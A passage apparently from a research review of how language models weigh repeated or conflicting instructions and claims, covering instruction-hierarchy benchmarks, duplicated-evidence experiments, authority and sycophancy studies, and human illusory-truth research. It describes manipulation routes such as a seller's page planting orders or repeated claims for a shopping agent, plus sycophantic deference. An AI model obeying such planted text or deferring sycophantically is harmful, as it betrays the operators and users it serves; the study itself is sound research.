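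Models still don't always follow a stated ranking. The gpt-oss models followed it in 92% and 94% of decided replies, but in only 48% and 72% of all usable replies. None of the 26 configurations followed even a two-level ranking in at least 95% of usable replies.

Longer rankings are even harder for models to follow. Laddha and colleagues cite ManyIH-Bench, a 2026 test that uses rankings with up to twelve levels, on which the best of 13 models scored 42.7%. On the benchmark's coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% without reasoning and 60.9% with a lot of reasoning.

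When a model picks the wrong instruction, the user may not find out. In WhoWins, at most 3% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, according to a keyword search.

### When several sources give the same instruction

The experiments described so far set one instruction against another. WhoWins also tested cases where two, three or four sources give the same instruction and the rest give something different. The agreeing sources use identical wording, so the model receives several copies of one instruction under different labels.

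A forecast is needed to tell whether agreement adds anything. A standard approach gives every instruction a strength, v, and assumes that the model chooses among them in proportion:

chance of following instruction i = v_i / (sum of all the strengths)

If two sources agree, the forecast adds their chances together. With three equally strong sources, the option that two of them support should win two-thirds of the time. If the lone source is three times as strong as each of the others, it should win 60% of the time. The researchers estimated the strengths from two-way conflicts and accounted for the order of the instructions.

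Two-way results don't have to predict larger conflicts, which is why the forecast needed testing. Consider two imaginary models that rank instructions A, B and C differently from one occasion to the next:

| Order of preference | How often in model 1 | How often in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 50% | 20% |
| B, then A, then C | 20% | 50% |
| C, then B, then A | 30% | 0% |
| C, then A, then B | 0% | 30% |

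Both models follow instruction A over instruction B half the time, and follow either one over instruction C 70% of the time. Two-way tests could not distinguish the models, however many were run. But when all three instructions conflict, model 1 follows A half the time and model 2 follows B half the time.

The forecasts worked moderately well. Adding a strength for each source to a forecast based on order alone improved predictions of larger conflicts in ten of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations and both gpt-oss models. On Qwen 3, where order mattered more than the source, it improved predictions in only three of the ten configurations.

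In the trials with agreeing sources, the option with more supporters was forecast to win about 68.5% of the time, with little variation between models. Giving every source one vote produces nearly the same figure.

| Sources for each option | Ways to divide the five sources | Share for the larger side by head count |
|---|---|---|
| Two against one | 30 | 66.7% |
| Three against one | 20 | 75% |
| Three against two | 10 | 60% |
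| Four against one | 5 | 80% |

Averaged over these 65 groupings, the head count gives the larger side about 69%.

The option with more supporters won between 66% and 75% of the time. The difference from the forecast ranged from −2.7 to +6.9 percentage points, and was clearly above zero in 13 of the 26 configurations and clearly below zero in two. Most of the gains were small, and neither gpt-oss model showed a gain. When all usable replies are counted, the option with more supporters won less often than forecast in most configurations, because these trials ended without a winner more often than forecast.

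The number of sources giving an instruction therefore matters, but their agreement adds little or no extra weight. If two equally strong sources conflict, the model follows each half the time. When a third agrees with one of them, the model follows that pair about two-thirds of the time, as we would expect if each source had an equal chance of being followed.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model adds up the support for each option. Suppose a model always follows the last instruction. In trials with two sources against one, the last instruction comes from the larger side two-thirds of the time, so that side wins that often. A model that weighed all three instructions equally would produce the same average.

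The two kinds of model would respond very differently to persistent reminders. If the shopping agent has 50 copies of "prefer the cheapest option" and one request for durability, and is equally likely to follow any of the 51, it should follow the rule 50 times out of 51, or 98% of the time. If it follows only the latest instruction, the first 49 copies add nothing, and temporary reminders would work just as well. The strong effect of order on Qwen 3 makes the second account more plausible for that family, but the averages from WhoWins aren't enough to decide between the two.

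Fifty reminders from one source also differ from single reminders from fifty sources. When a user, a tool result and a saved note all ask for the same format, the model has three apparently separate reasons to use it. Automatic reminders from one operator provide only one reason, however many times the software inserts them. A model that recognized this would give the copies less combined weight than separate sources, but otherwise it might count each copy as a new source. WhoWins didn't test repetition by a single source, so it doesn't show which happens.

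Agreement between sources does not always justify giving them more weight. Under the instruction hierarchy, a tool result and a saved webpage still rank below the operator when they agree. If a model follows them over the operator because there are more of them, their influence is outsized.

Telling a model that many people agree with an instruction can have a large effect, even when the instruction appears only once. Geng and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in one user message and attributed one to a majority, for example "90% of surveyed experts", and the other to a minority. The three models tested followed the majority's instruction in 62% to 78% of replies that satisfied exactly one of the two. Each instruction was tested with both labels, so a model that ignored the labels would have scored about 50%. The same models favoured the system message over the user message only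 14% to 48% of the time, although that test also differed in the order of the instructions and how they were divided into messages.

A model could also misjudge a repeated rule by reading 50 copies as a sign of wide support and giving the rule extra weight for that reason alone. Other experiments have directly tested whether repeated statements of fact have this effect. For instructions, the small bonus for agreement in WhoWins suggests that any such effect is modest in open models, at least with up to four sources on one side.

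### Newer models and more realistic prompts

Training can make models follow the higher-authority instruction more consistently when instructions conflict. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, and kept generating new attacks for it to resist. Its average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour in general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its other abilities barely declined.

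These scores are far above the 10% to 46% in Control Illusion, although the tests differ. If a model nearly always follows the higher-ranking instruction, repetition can rarely change the outcome. It could still matter when the instructions have equal authority, or when a rule such as "prefer the cheapest option" leaves room for judgement. Guo and colleagues warn that models can learn to refuse too much during this kind of training, so a high score for respecting the hierarchy doesn't by itself show that a model weighs instructions sensibly.

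McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested conflicts between system and user messages separately from conflicts between users and tool results, and found that strong performance on the first did not guarantee similar performance on the second. An operator who finds that a model follows the system prompt over a conflicting user message still needs to check whether it follows the user over conflicting instructions in a webpage.

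WhoWins tested no closed models, so its exact win rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems. Companies can add hidden instructions to those systems, which makes it harder for researchers to control everything the model reads. All of the text was in English, most instructions were a single line, and each trial involved only one task. A long conversation would give the model many more earlier replies to copy.

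One WhoWins experiment shows that realistic text can change the results. The researchers placed each instruction from 50 of the scenarios inside a longer document, such as a system prompt of about 200 words or a page of saved notes. The win rate of an operator's instruction that came first fell from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b, from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b, and from 47% to 15% on Qwen3.5-122B without reasoning. It rose on some models with a weak preference for the operator, such as Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, where it went from 10% to 27%.

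Order became more important on both gpt-oss models. In conflicts that didn't involve the operator, the later instruction's win rate on gpt-oss-120b rose from 51% to 61%. A model that seems unaffected by order in a short test may therefore favour recent text in an ordinary deployment, where the operator's rule is one sentence in the middle of a long prompt.

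## Experiments that set repeated claims against credible sources

The studies in this section test factual claims rather than instructions. A shopping agent can accept or doubt a seller's claim that "this kettle lasts ten years", but it should ignore an order to "buy this kettle" hidden in the product page, because the seller has no authority over it. The studies are still relevant to repeated instructions because they compare repetition directly with authority. The researchers give one side of a disagreement a more credible source and the other an extra copy of its claim, then measure which side the model takes.

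Outsized weight is also easier to recognize with factual claims than with instructions. Repeating the same report from the same source adds no evidence, so it should hardly change a model's answer, whereas repeating an instruction might indicate that the rule still applies or that it matters to the operator.

### A government register against a social media user

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models settle disagreements between sources. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

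The researchers used invented facts so that the models could not rely on their training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, two tables list the same job, height and eye colour for a woman called Sarah Kim, but one gives her birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

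The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, named individuals, and social media users with handles such as @AthleticStub3286. Each source's name appeared in the heading of its table.

Each prompt asked about the disputed detail and offered the two answers as A and B. Instead of having the model write a reply, the researchers read its probabilities for the two letters. They tested each pair in both orders, because many models lean towards a table in a particular position. Their measure compares the same conflict with and without named sources:

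source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

In an invented example, a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% when the registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other, the preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes any bias towards one date that is unrelated to the sources.

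When no claim was repeated, every model favoured information from a named source over information labelled "No source available". Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked highest overall.

### What a second copy changed

The researchers then gave the social media answer more support in three ways, each time against a single government table. The table below shows how much each arrangement changed the source preference, on average, compared with one social media user against one government table.

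| Support for the social media answer | Users | Printed tables | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

All 13 models favoured the social media answer whenever its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government's answer.

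The number of printed copies therefore influenced the models more than the number of sources did. The shared-table arrangement may understate the effect of a second source, since a name in a heading is much easier to overlook than an extra table. But the other two arrangements both have two tables, and there a second user added only about four points.

Position can't explain the whole effect. Schuster and colleagues tested every order of the three tables, so each position held a social media table two-thirds of the time. A model that always chose the table in one position, such as the last, would pick the social media answer in half of the two-table prompts and two-thirds of the three-table prompts, a shift of about 17 points.

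Counting each table as one vote also gives too small a shift. Suppose a model chooses the social media answer with probability p when there is one copy, and a second copy doubles that side's strength. The probability becomes:

2p / (1 + p)

The increase is never more than about 17 points for any value of p. An average shift of 30 points suggests that the models tended to side with whichever answer had more tables. In WhoWins, by contrast, agreeing instructions won only about as often as a head count would predict. Repetition may therefore affect factual answers more than instructions, although the two studies used different models and very different tasks.

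Most models also preferred a table labelled "No source available" to one with a named source when the unsourced table appeared twice and the sourced one once. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so credibility still had some influence.

These reversals are less impressive when the original preference was weak. Gemma-3-4B's preference for a government agency over a social media user was only 3.4 points, so almost any influence could have reversed it; repetition shifted it by 33.2 points. The model's preference for a government agency over no source was stronger, at 29.6 points, but repetition shifted it by 45.9 points and reversed it too.

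The researchers compare this pattern to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after seeing it before.

### Telling or training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues added an instruction telling the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking of sources.

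Training worked better. The researchers made two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that they could adjust. The teacher received each conflict without repetition. The student received it both without repetition and with one of the tables repeated, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities in both cases. The training minimized this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

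D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the term weighted 0.8 penalizes the student for changing its answer because of a copy. Another 200 training steps used only the comparison without repetition, to preserve the original preferences.

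The researchers trained the student on conflicts between newspapers and individuals. They then tested it on conflicts involving government agencies and social media users, with an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and no source, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between an agency and a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

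Training can therefore remove most of a small model's sensitivity to copies without making it ignore sources. The experiment covered one model and one kind of question, and the researchers don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. They note that deleting the duplicate tables would have solved the problem here, but duplicates are harder to identify in real collections of documents.

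### Four copies or four different documents

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) compared repeated evidence with new evidence in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. They used disputed yes-or-no questions and real text supporting each side. A prompt began with two records for one answer and one for the other. The researchers then added either three more copies of the lone record or three different records supporting the same answer as the lone record.

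The table shows the results for web pages. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the answer that gained the extra records.

| Model | Three more copies | Three different records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.88 | 40.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.06 | 42.21 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.24 | 9.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.14 | 53.44 |

Copies of the same document had 70% to 96% of the effect of different documents. The models distinguished the two somewhat, but much less than a careful reader would.

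Larger models were no better at resisting repetition. Two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, shifted by 31 to 52 points when the lone record appeared four times, depending on the model and the set of questions. Phi-4 was much more sensitive to copies than the smaller Phi-4-mini.

A separate test varied the number of copies more widely, which is closer to how persistent reminders accumulate. Two independent records supported the correct answer to a factual question, while one record supporting a wrong answer appeared between one and eight times. Going from one copy to eight reduced accuracy by 27.02 points in Phi-4-mini, 4.35 in Qwen3-4B and 1.42 in Qwen3-8B, though the drop in Qwen3-8B is small enough to be chance.

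Eight copies barely moved Qwen3-8B on the factual questions, although four copies moved it by more than 30 points on the disputed ones. The factual questions had correct answers that the model may have learned in training, which may have made its answers harder to change. If so, the effect of a copy depends on how open the question is. Phi-4-mini was the least sensitive model in one test and the most sensitive in the other, so a single test can't rank models by their general sensitivity to repetition.

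Liu and colleagues also labeled records that came from the same source and told the models to count them as one. This instruction reduced the effect of copies by at least five points in only three of eight combinations of model and question set. In the test with eight copies, a similar instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by a further seven points.

### Dividing the same text into more records

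Text can also gain influence without repetition. Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words each. Dividing the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10.27 to 32.66 points.

Some of that increase came from the extra headings and labels. When the researchers gave both versions six slots, with the same headings and total length, the increase ranged from 0.63 to 9.95 points. In another test with invented product reviews, dividing the text made three models more likely to favor the side it supported, but made Mistral-7B less likely to do so.

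This may partly explain why two social media users sharing one table had so little influence in *Whose Facts Win?*, since the model received only one item. It also resembles the WhoWins finding that models treat conflicting instructions differently when each has its own message. If the same is true of repeated instructions, fifty reminders in separate messages could carry more weight than fifty copies in one block of the system prompt.

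### Whether newer models discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, as did Liu and colleagues. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The scenarios were fictional. In one, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10:00, and later messages report where it was at other times. The model must then choose which of two cabinets the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00.

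To separate the effect of repeating an observation from the effect of corroborating it, the researchers built up the later evidence in steps. First, one messenger relayed an observation once, then twice. Next, a second messenger relayed the same observation in place of the repeat. Finally, the second messenger relayed an independent observation instead. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the share of answers that followed the reports.

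| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger passes on the same observation | Second messenger has an independent observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, barely responding to the repeated report but responding strongly to independent evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the repeated report noticeably more weight. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to follow a report after its messenger repeated it. That protects it from manipulation by repetition, but it is a mistake, because repeating a claim doesn't make it less likely to be true. The experiment doesn't show why GPT-6 Sol responded this way.

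All five models that Zhang and colleagues tested responded more to independent evidence than to a repeat. This is a better result than Liu and colleagues found in smaller models, but Zhang and colleagues added only one extra copy.

The same study shows that a model can identify the more credible source without giving it more weight. In one set of scenarios, two sources disagreed, and past checks had confirmed seven of eight reports from one and four of eight from the other. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8-27B all named the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. This moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33.0, GPT-5.4's by 6.3 and Qwen3.8-27B's by zero. An operator could ask a model which of two instructions has more authority, get the right answer, and still find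 that the model follows the other one.

A written rule made some models give more weight to sources' records. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models an organized list of the evidence, with or without a rule to consider each source's record and not treat repeated reports as independent support. The rule raised the effect of swapping the sources' records by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 points in Qwen3.6-27B.

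The rule changed the effect of repetition less consistently. In both Qwen models, a repeat lowered the share of answers that followed the report. Adding the rule shrank that drop from 9.2 points to 1.6 in Qwen3.6-27B but increased it from 12.2 to 17.2 in Qwen3.5-27B.

These differences mostly disappeared when a trusted record stated where the binder was at 14:00, and the stronger models then answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Repetition and source history mattered when the evidence left room for judgement, as an instruction to "prefer" the cheapest kettle also does.

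### The effect of a credible label

A label can have a large effect without repetition. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. They then added one note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, didn't give more wrong answers. In most of the models, the note had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested the same wrong answer.

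In all five open models, notes labeled as hedged suggestions changed the fewest answers and notes labeled as coming from a verified source changed the most, even though every note named the same wrong answer.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found similar deference in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

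Deference varied widely, even between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a credible source's answer in 98% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 27%. In half of all cases the source was right and the model had initially been wrong, so Opus 5 also rejected useful corrections. A model that resists repeated claims might do so because it resists new information in general.

Neither study varied the number of copies, so they don't show whether repetition would overcome a label as strong as "verified source". They show that some models give labels far more weight than Gemma-3-4B gave to the name of a government agency. But a "verified source" label is only text, so a dishonest seller can write it as easily as repeat a claim.

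### From claims to instructions

Using these results to predict that repeated instructions gain outsized weight requires four premises:

- Extra copies give a claim more weight than its evidence justifies.
- Models weigh instructions in much the same way as they weigh claims.
- A source's credibility works like an instruction's authority.
- Choosing between two answers in a single prompt predicts how an agent acts over a conversation.

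There is strong evidence that small and medium-sized open models give repeated claims too much weight. The evidence for newer models is mixed. A single repeat moved Claude Opus 4.7 towards a claim, moved GPT-6 Sol away from it and barely affected GPT-5.4. Because the results differ between models, they can't support a single prediction about repeated instructions for all of them.

Claims and instructions may affect a model in similar ways, because attention and copying operate on any text, whatever its purpose. In open models, Shapira and colleagues found that removing a small set of weights that supported deference to users made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. One part of a model can therefore support several related behaviours, although both behaviours here involve accepting claims rather than following instructions.

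Kumar and Chopra found more separation between the effects of sources and users. They identified one pattern in a model's internal numbers that accompanied a wrong answer from a source, and another that accompanied a wrong answer from a user. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points in three models, but had a much smaller effect on agreement with the wrong user. If models process endorsements from sources and users differently, they may well process instructions differently from both.

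Training can widen the gap between how a model treats repeated orders and how it treats repeated claims. Kumar and Chopra note that training a model on the instruction hierarchy teaches it which orders to follow, but not which factual claims to accept. The shopping agent could ignore "buy this kettle" on a seller's page and still buy the kettle because the page claims three times that it lasts ten years. Another model could do the reverse, ignoring repeated claims but giving repeated orders extra weight.

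Agreement between independent witnesses also usually makes a claim more credible, but agreement between web pages doesn't give their instructions any authority. A habit of counting reports could therefore help a model judge facts but harm how it handles instructions.

*Whose Facts Win?* named its sources in table headings, all within one message. An operator's authority normally comes from the system or developer role, which some models learn to prioritise. A model that favours a repeated table over one from a government agency might still follow a system message over a repeated order in a tool result. The analogy between a credible source and an operator is closer for models such as Qwen 3, which gave the system role little protection in WhoWins.

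The premise about predicting an agent's actions has the least support. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, with no reasoning or written answer. In a separate test without repetition, they let the models say that the question couldn't be answered. Most models rarely did, and their preferences between sources remained, so the forced choice did not create those preferences. They did not report this check for repeated tables.

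Repetition has a smaller effect when models write out their answers, but it still shifts them. When Liu and colleagues had three models write "Yes" or "No" and then one sentence of explanation, repeating a record four times shifted the answers by 16 to 21 points. The same models shifted by 31 to 52 points in the main test, which compared the probabilities of the two answers. The models wrote their explanations after answering, so they had no chance to reason before choosing. A model that first works through who said what might be affected less.

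Repeating the *Whose Facts Win?* experiment with instructions in place of tables would directly test whether repetition gives an order extra weight. An operator's rule would appear once in the system message, and a conflicting order would come from one tool result, from the same tool result printed twice, or from two different tools. The model would reason as usual and then act. If it disobeyed the operator more often when the same result was printed twice than when it was printed once, repetition would have given the order influence that its source could not justify.

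## Repetition effects in people, and tests for them in models

Psychologists have studied repetition mostly with statements, opinions and advertisements, so their experiments don't show directly whether people obey a rule more often when they hear it again. The experiments do suggest several reasons why a repeated message can sway a judgement, and researchers have adapted one of the designs for language models.

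### Repeated statements seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, whether or not they were true, and stayed the same for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

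*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repetition raised truth ratings slightly, by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones.

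The effect of repetition was 0.42 if people first saw a statement while rating something irrelevant, such as how interesting it was, but only 0.10 if they first saw it while judging whether it was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, to −0.18.

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know it is false. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), found this effect for statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as a claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth.

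The evidence is mixed on whether an unreliable source weakens the effect of repetition. In *Reading is believing*, undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, and statements they had read several times seemed more valid whichever source they came from. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite Begg and colleagues (1992) for a similar conclusion. But when Ye and colleagues pooled 16 results from experiments in which the source marked a statement as false, the average effect was −0.73, meaning people rated those statements as less true than new ones. Memory may explain the disagreement, because a source's poor reputation can only help people who still remember where a statement came from when they judge it.

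### How much each extra copy adds

Most of these studies repeat a statement no more than three times, but Hassan and Barber repeated some statements up to 27 times. Their participants first rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements that included these repetitions. A week later, 57 people rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen the week before | Average truth rating |
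|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

One earlier viewing raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next eight together added 0.52. Another 18 viewings added 0.09, which could be chance.

Hassan and Barber describe this pattern as logarithmic, meaning that the rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of viewings plus one. But they compared the logarithm only with a straight line, and the averages in the table flatten faster than a logarithm does. On a logarithmic curve, the rise between 9 and 27 viewings would be about one and a half times the rise produced by the first viewing, but in the data it was about a seventh. If the shopping agent responded to reminders as these people responded to trivia, a second copy of "prefer the cheapest option" would matter, but the difference between 10 copies and 50 would be hard to detect.

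Seeing an unfamiliar, neutral thing repeatedly can also make people like it more, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 and called the mere exposure effect. According to a meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, liking rises until about 62 exposures and then falls. This effect is easy to confuse with repetition's effect on perceived truth, because a person who feels warmer towards anything familiar might also rate it as truer. Telling the two apart requires ratings of something other than truth.

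### One person who sounds like several

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, studied what happens when one person makes the same point several times. This is closer to a repeated instruction than repeated trivia is, because trivia statements don't come from a speaker who wants something.

In their first experiment, 177 students read comments from an invented focus group about preserving open space in New Jersey, then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 56.9% after one comment, 66.0% after three comments from the same person and 72.2% after three comments from three different people.

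Weaver and colleagues report that across their studies, one person speaking three times was on average 90% as influential as three people. That figure seems to be a ratio of the ratings themselves, and by this measure one person speaking once was already 79% as influential as three people in the New Jersey experiment (56.9 divided by 72.2). The increase over a single comment is a more informative measure. Three people added 15.3 points to the estimate and one repetitive person added 9.1, or 59% as much. Even at 59%, students gave a repetitive speaker far more weight than one opinion deserves. The result also suggests that people distinguish repetition from independent opinions better than the open models in *Whose Facts Win?*, which gave one user's duplicated table nearly as much weight as tables from two users.

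Another experiment measured a decision by asking sixty students to imagine advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. Their willingness to recommend it, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.45 after one employee's comment in favour and 4.55 after three comments, whether those came from the same employee or from three different ones. However, the three comments gave different reasons, so students who read all of them had better grounds for the recommendation.

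Weaver and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact copies. They showed 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party, and some students saw the same text printed three times. The repetition was apparently a quirk of the email software, so the students had no reason to read it as emphasis. Estimated support within the party was 38.3% with one copy and 44.2% with three. The difference remained among the 271 students who correctly reported that there was one sender and that any copies were identical. This is the clearest evidence in people that copies can add weight by themselves, though the gain of about six percentage points is modest.

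Prior knowledge limited the effect of repetition, at least at first. When one person repeatedly urged the invented Belgian party to soften its position on abortion, estimated support rose from 42.7% to 62.8%. Repetition made no significant difference for the Republican Party, whose position the students knew. In a later experiment, Princeton students estimated how many of their peers wanted professional schools, an idea they knew was unpopular on campus. One student's repeated comments had no significant effect on immediate estimates. But when students first read an unrelated article for about five minutes, repetition raised the average estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a 1-to-7 scale.

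People can also think an opinion is popular without adopting it. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which one student argued for compulsory final exams. Participants who read three arguments from that student were no more persuaded than those who read one.

### When repetition weakens a message

People and other animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, a form of learning called habituation. It is the usual explanation for why people stop noticing a safety warning they see every day. Hassan and Barber note that neurons also fire less with each repetition, and that some researchers take this as a sign that the brain is processing the stimulus more easily. Habituation could therefore help explain why each extra repetition adds less to a statement's apparent truth.

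People can also resist a message because they notice the pressure, as they do when someone nags them. Psychologists call this reactance. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme that stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A simple average would hide both effects because they partly cancel out.

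The balance between them may shift as repetitions increase. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) found that agreement with a persuasive message rose and then fell as they repeated it. In advertising, according to another meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, attitudes improve for about ten exposures and then decline. Hassan and Barber's own trivia ratings showed no decline after 27 exposures, perhaps because trivia doesn't come across as a sales pitch. An instruction is closer to a sales pitch because it is meant to change what someone does. A person who heard "prefer the cheapest option" fifty times might well comply less than one who heard it twice.

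### Which causes could apply to a model

The most common explanation of the illusory truth effect is that repeated sentences are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people make this mistake because they are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. Statements that rhyme or are clearly printed also seem truer.

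Weaver and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by timing how quickly students recognized words such as "tree" and "nature" after reading about open space. Students who had read three comments from one person recognized these words faster, relative to neutral words, than students who had read only one. But accounting for recognition speed reduced the link between repetition and estimated support only from 0.17 to 0.14. Most of the effect must have come from something else, or from a kind of familiarity that the timing test didn't capture.

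The nearest counterpart in a model is predictability. Once a sentence is in the context, the model can usually predict a second copy more easily, partly because some attention heads copy earlier text. But nobody has shown that models treat predictable text as more likely to be true, or predictable instructions as more binding. Researchers could test this by making a claim easier to predict without repeating it, for example by making it rhyme.

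People can forget where they heard a claim, but models have no close counterpart to this while the full conversation remains in the context. The Princeton students lost their resistance to a repeated opinion after only five minutes, probably because they became less aware of why it felt familiar. A model at turn 50 still receives each copy labeled with its role, even if it gives the role too little weight. The human problem could arise in a model if software replaces the conversation with a summary that keeps a repeated claim but omits who made it.

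Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links between a statement's concepts in a person's memory. The equivalent in a model would be a change to its learned parameters, which stay fixed while it answers requests.

The explanation that people infer something about the speaker applies more easily to models, since a model may also read repetition as emphasis. In one of Weaver and colleagues' experiments, students who read a repeated opinion rated the issue as more important to the group, at 5.02 compared with 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, but this didn't fully account for their higher estimates of the opinion's popularity. Weaver and colleagues point out that repetition could also lead to the opposite inference, since a person may repeat an opinion because nobody has accepted it yet.

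A model could also learn signs of habituation and reactance from human writing, for instance by continuing a conversation in which someone is tired of hearing the same request. It could show these signs without being tired or resentful. A learned distrust of people who insist might explain why GPT-6 Sol became less likely to follow a repeated report.

### The first direct test on a model

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to 1,000 people and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They ran the model 1,000 times with different selections of statements. Each person and each run of the model rated 32 statements, then a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The ratings covered truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful), on scales from 1 to 6.

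GPT-3 kept no memory between requests, so the researchers began the second prompt with a list of the model's earlier ratings. For example, a line might give the model's interest rating for "Most frogs are green" as 2. A statement therefore counted as previously seen when the context contained another copy of it.

The researchers fitted a line to the truth ratings of statements that participants had earlier rated for something else:

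rating of a repeated statement = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is the statement's average rating when it was new. The offset is the gain for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much the gain changes with each additional point of r. The offset was 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. With GPT-3's tilt of −0.18, a doubtful statement that started at 2 would gain 0.81 points, and a convincing one that started at 5 would gain 0.27.

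Repetition did not reliably raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment in either people or GPT-3, so a general liking for familiar statements can't explain the result. The truth effect also disappeared in both when the first rating had been about truth, though perhaps for different reasons. GPT-3 could copy its earlier truth rating from the prompt, whereas people had to rely on memory. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement's truth leads people to draw more on what they know and less on how familiar the statement feels.

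### Four models with four different patterns

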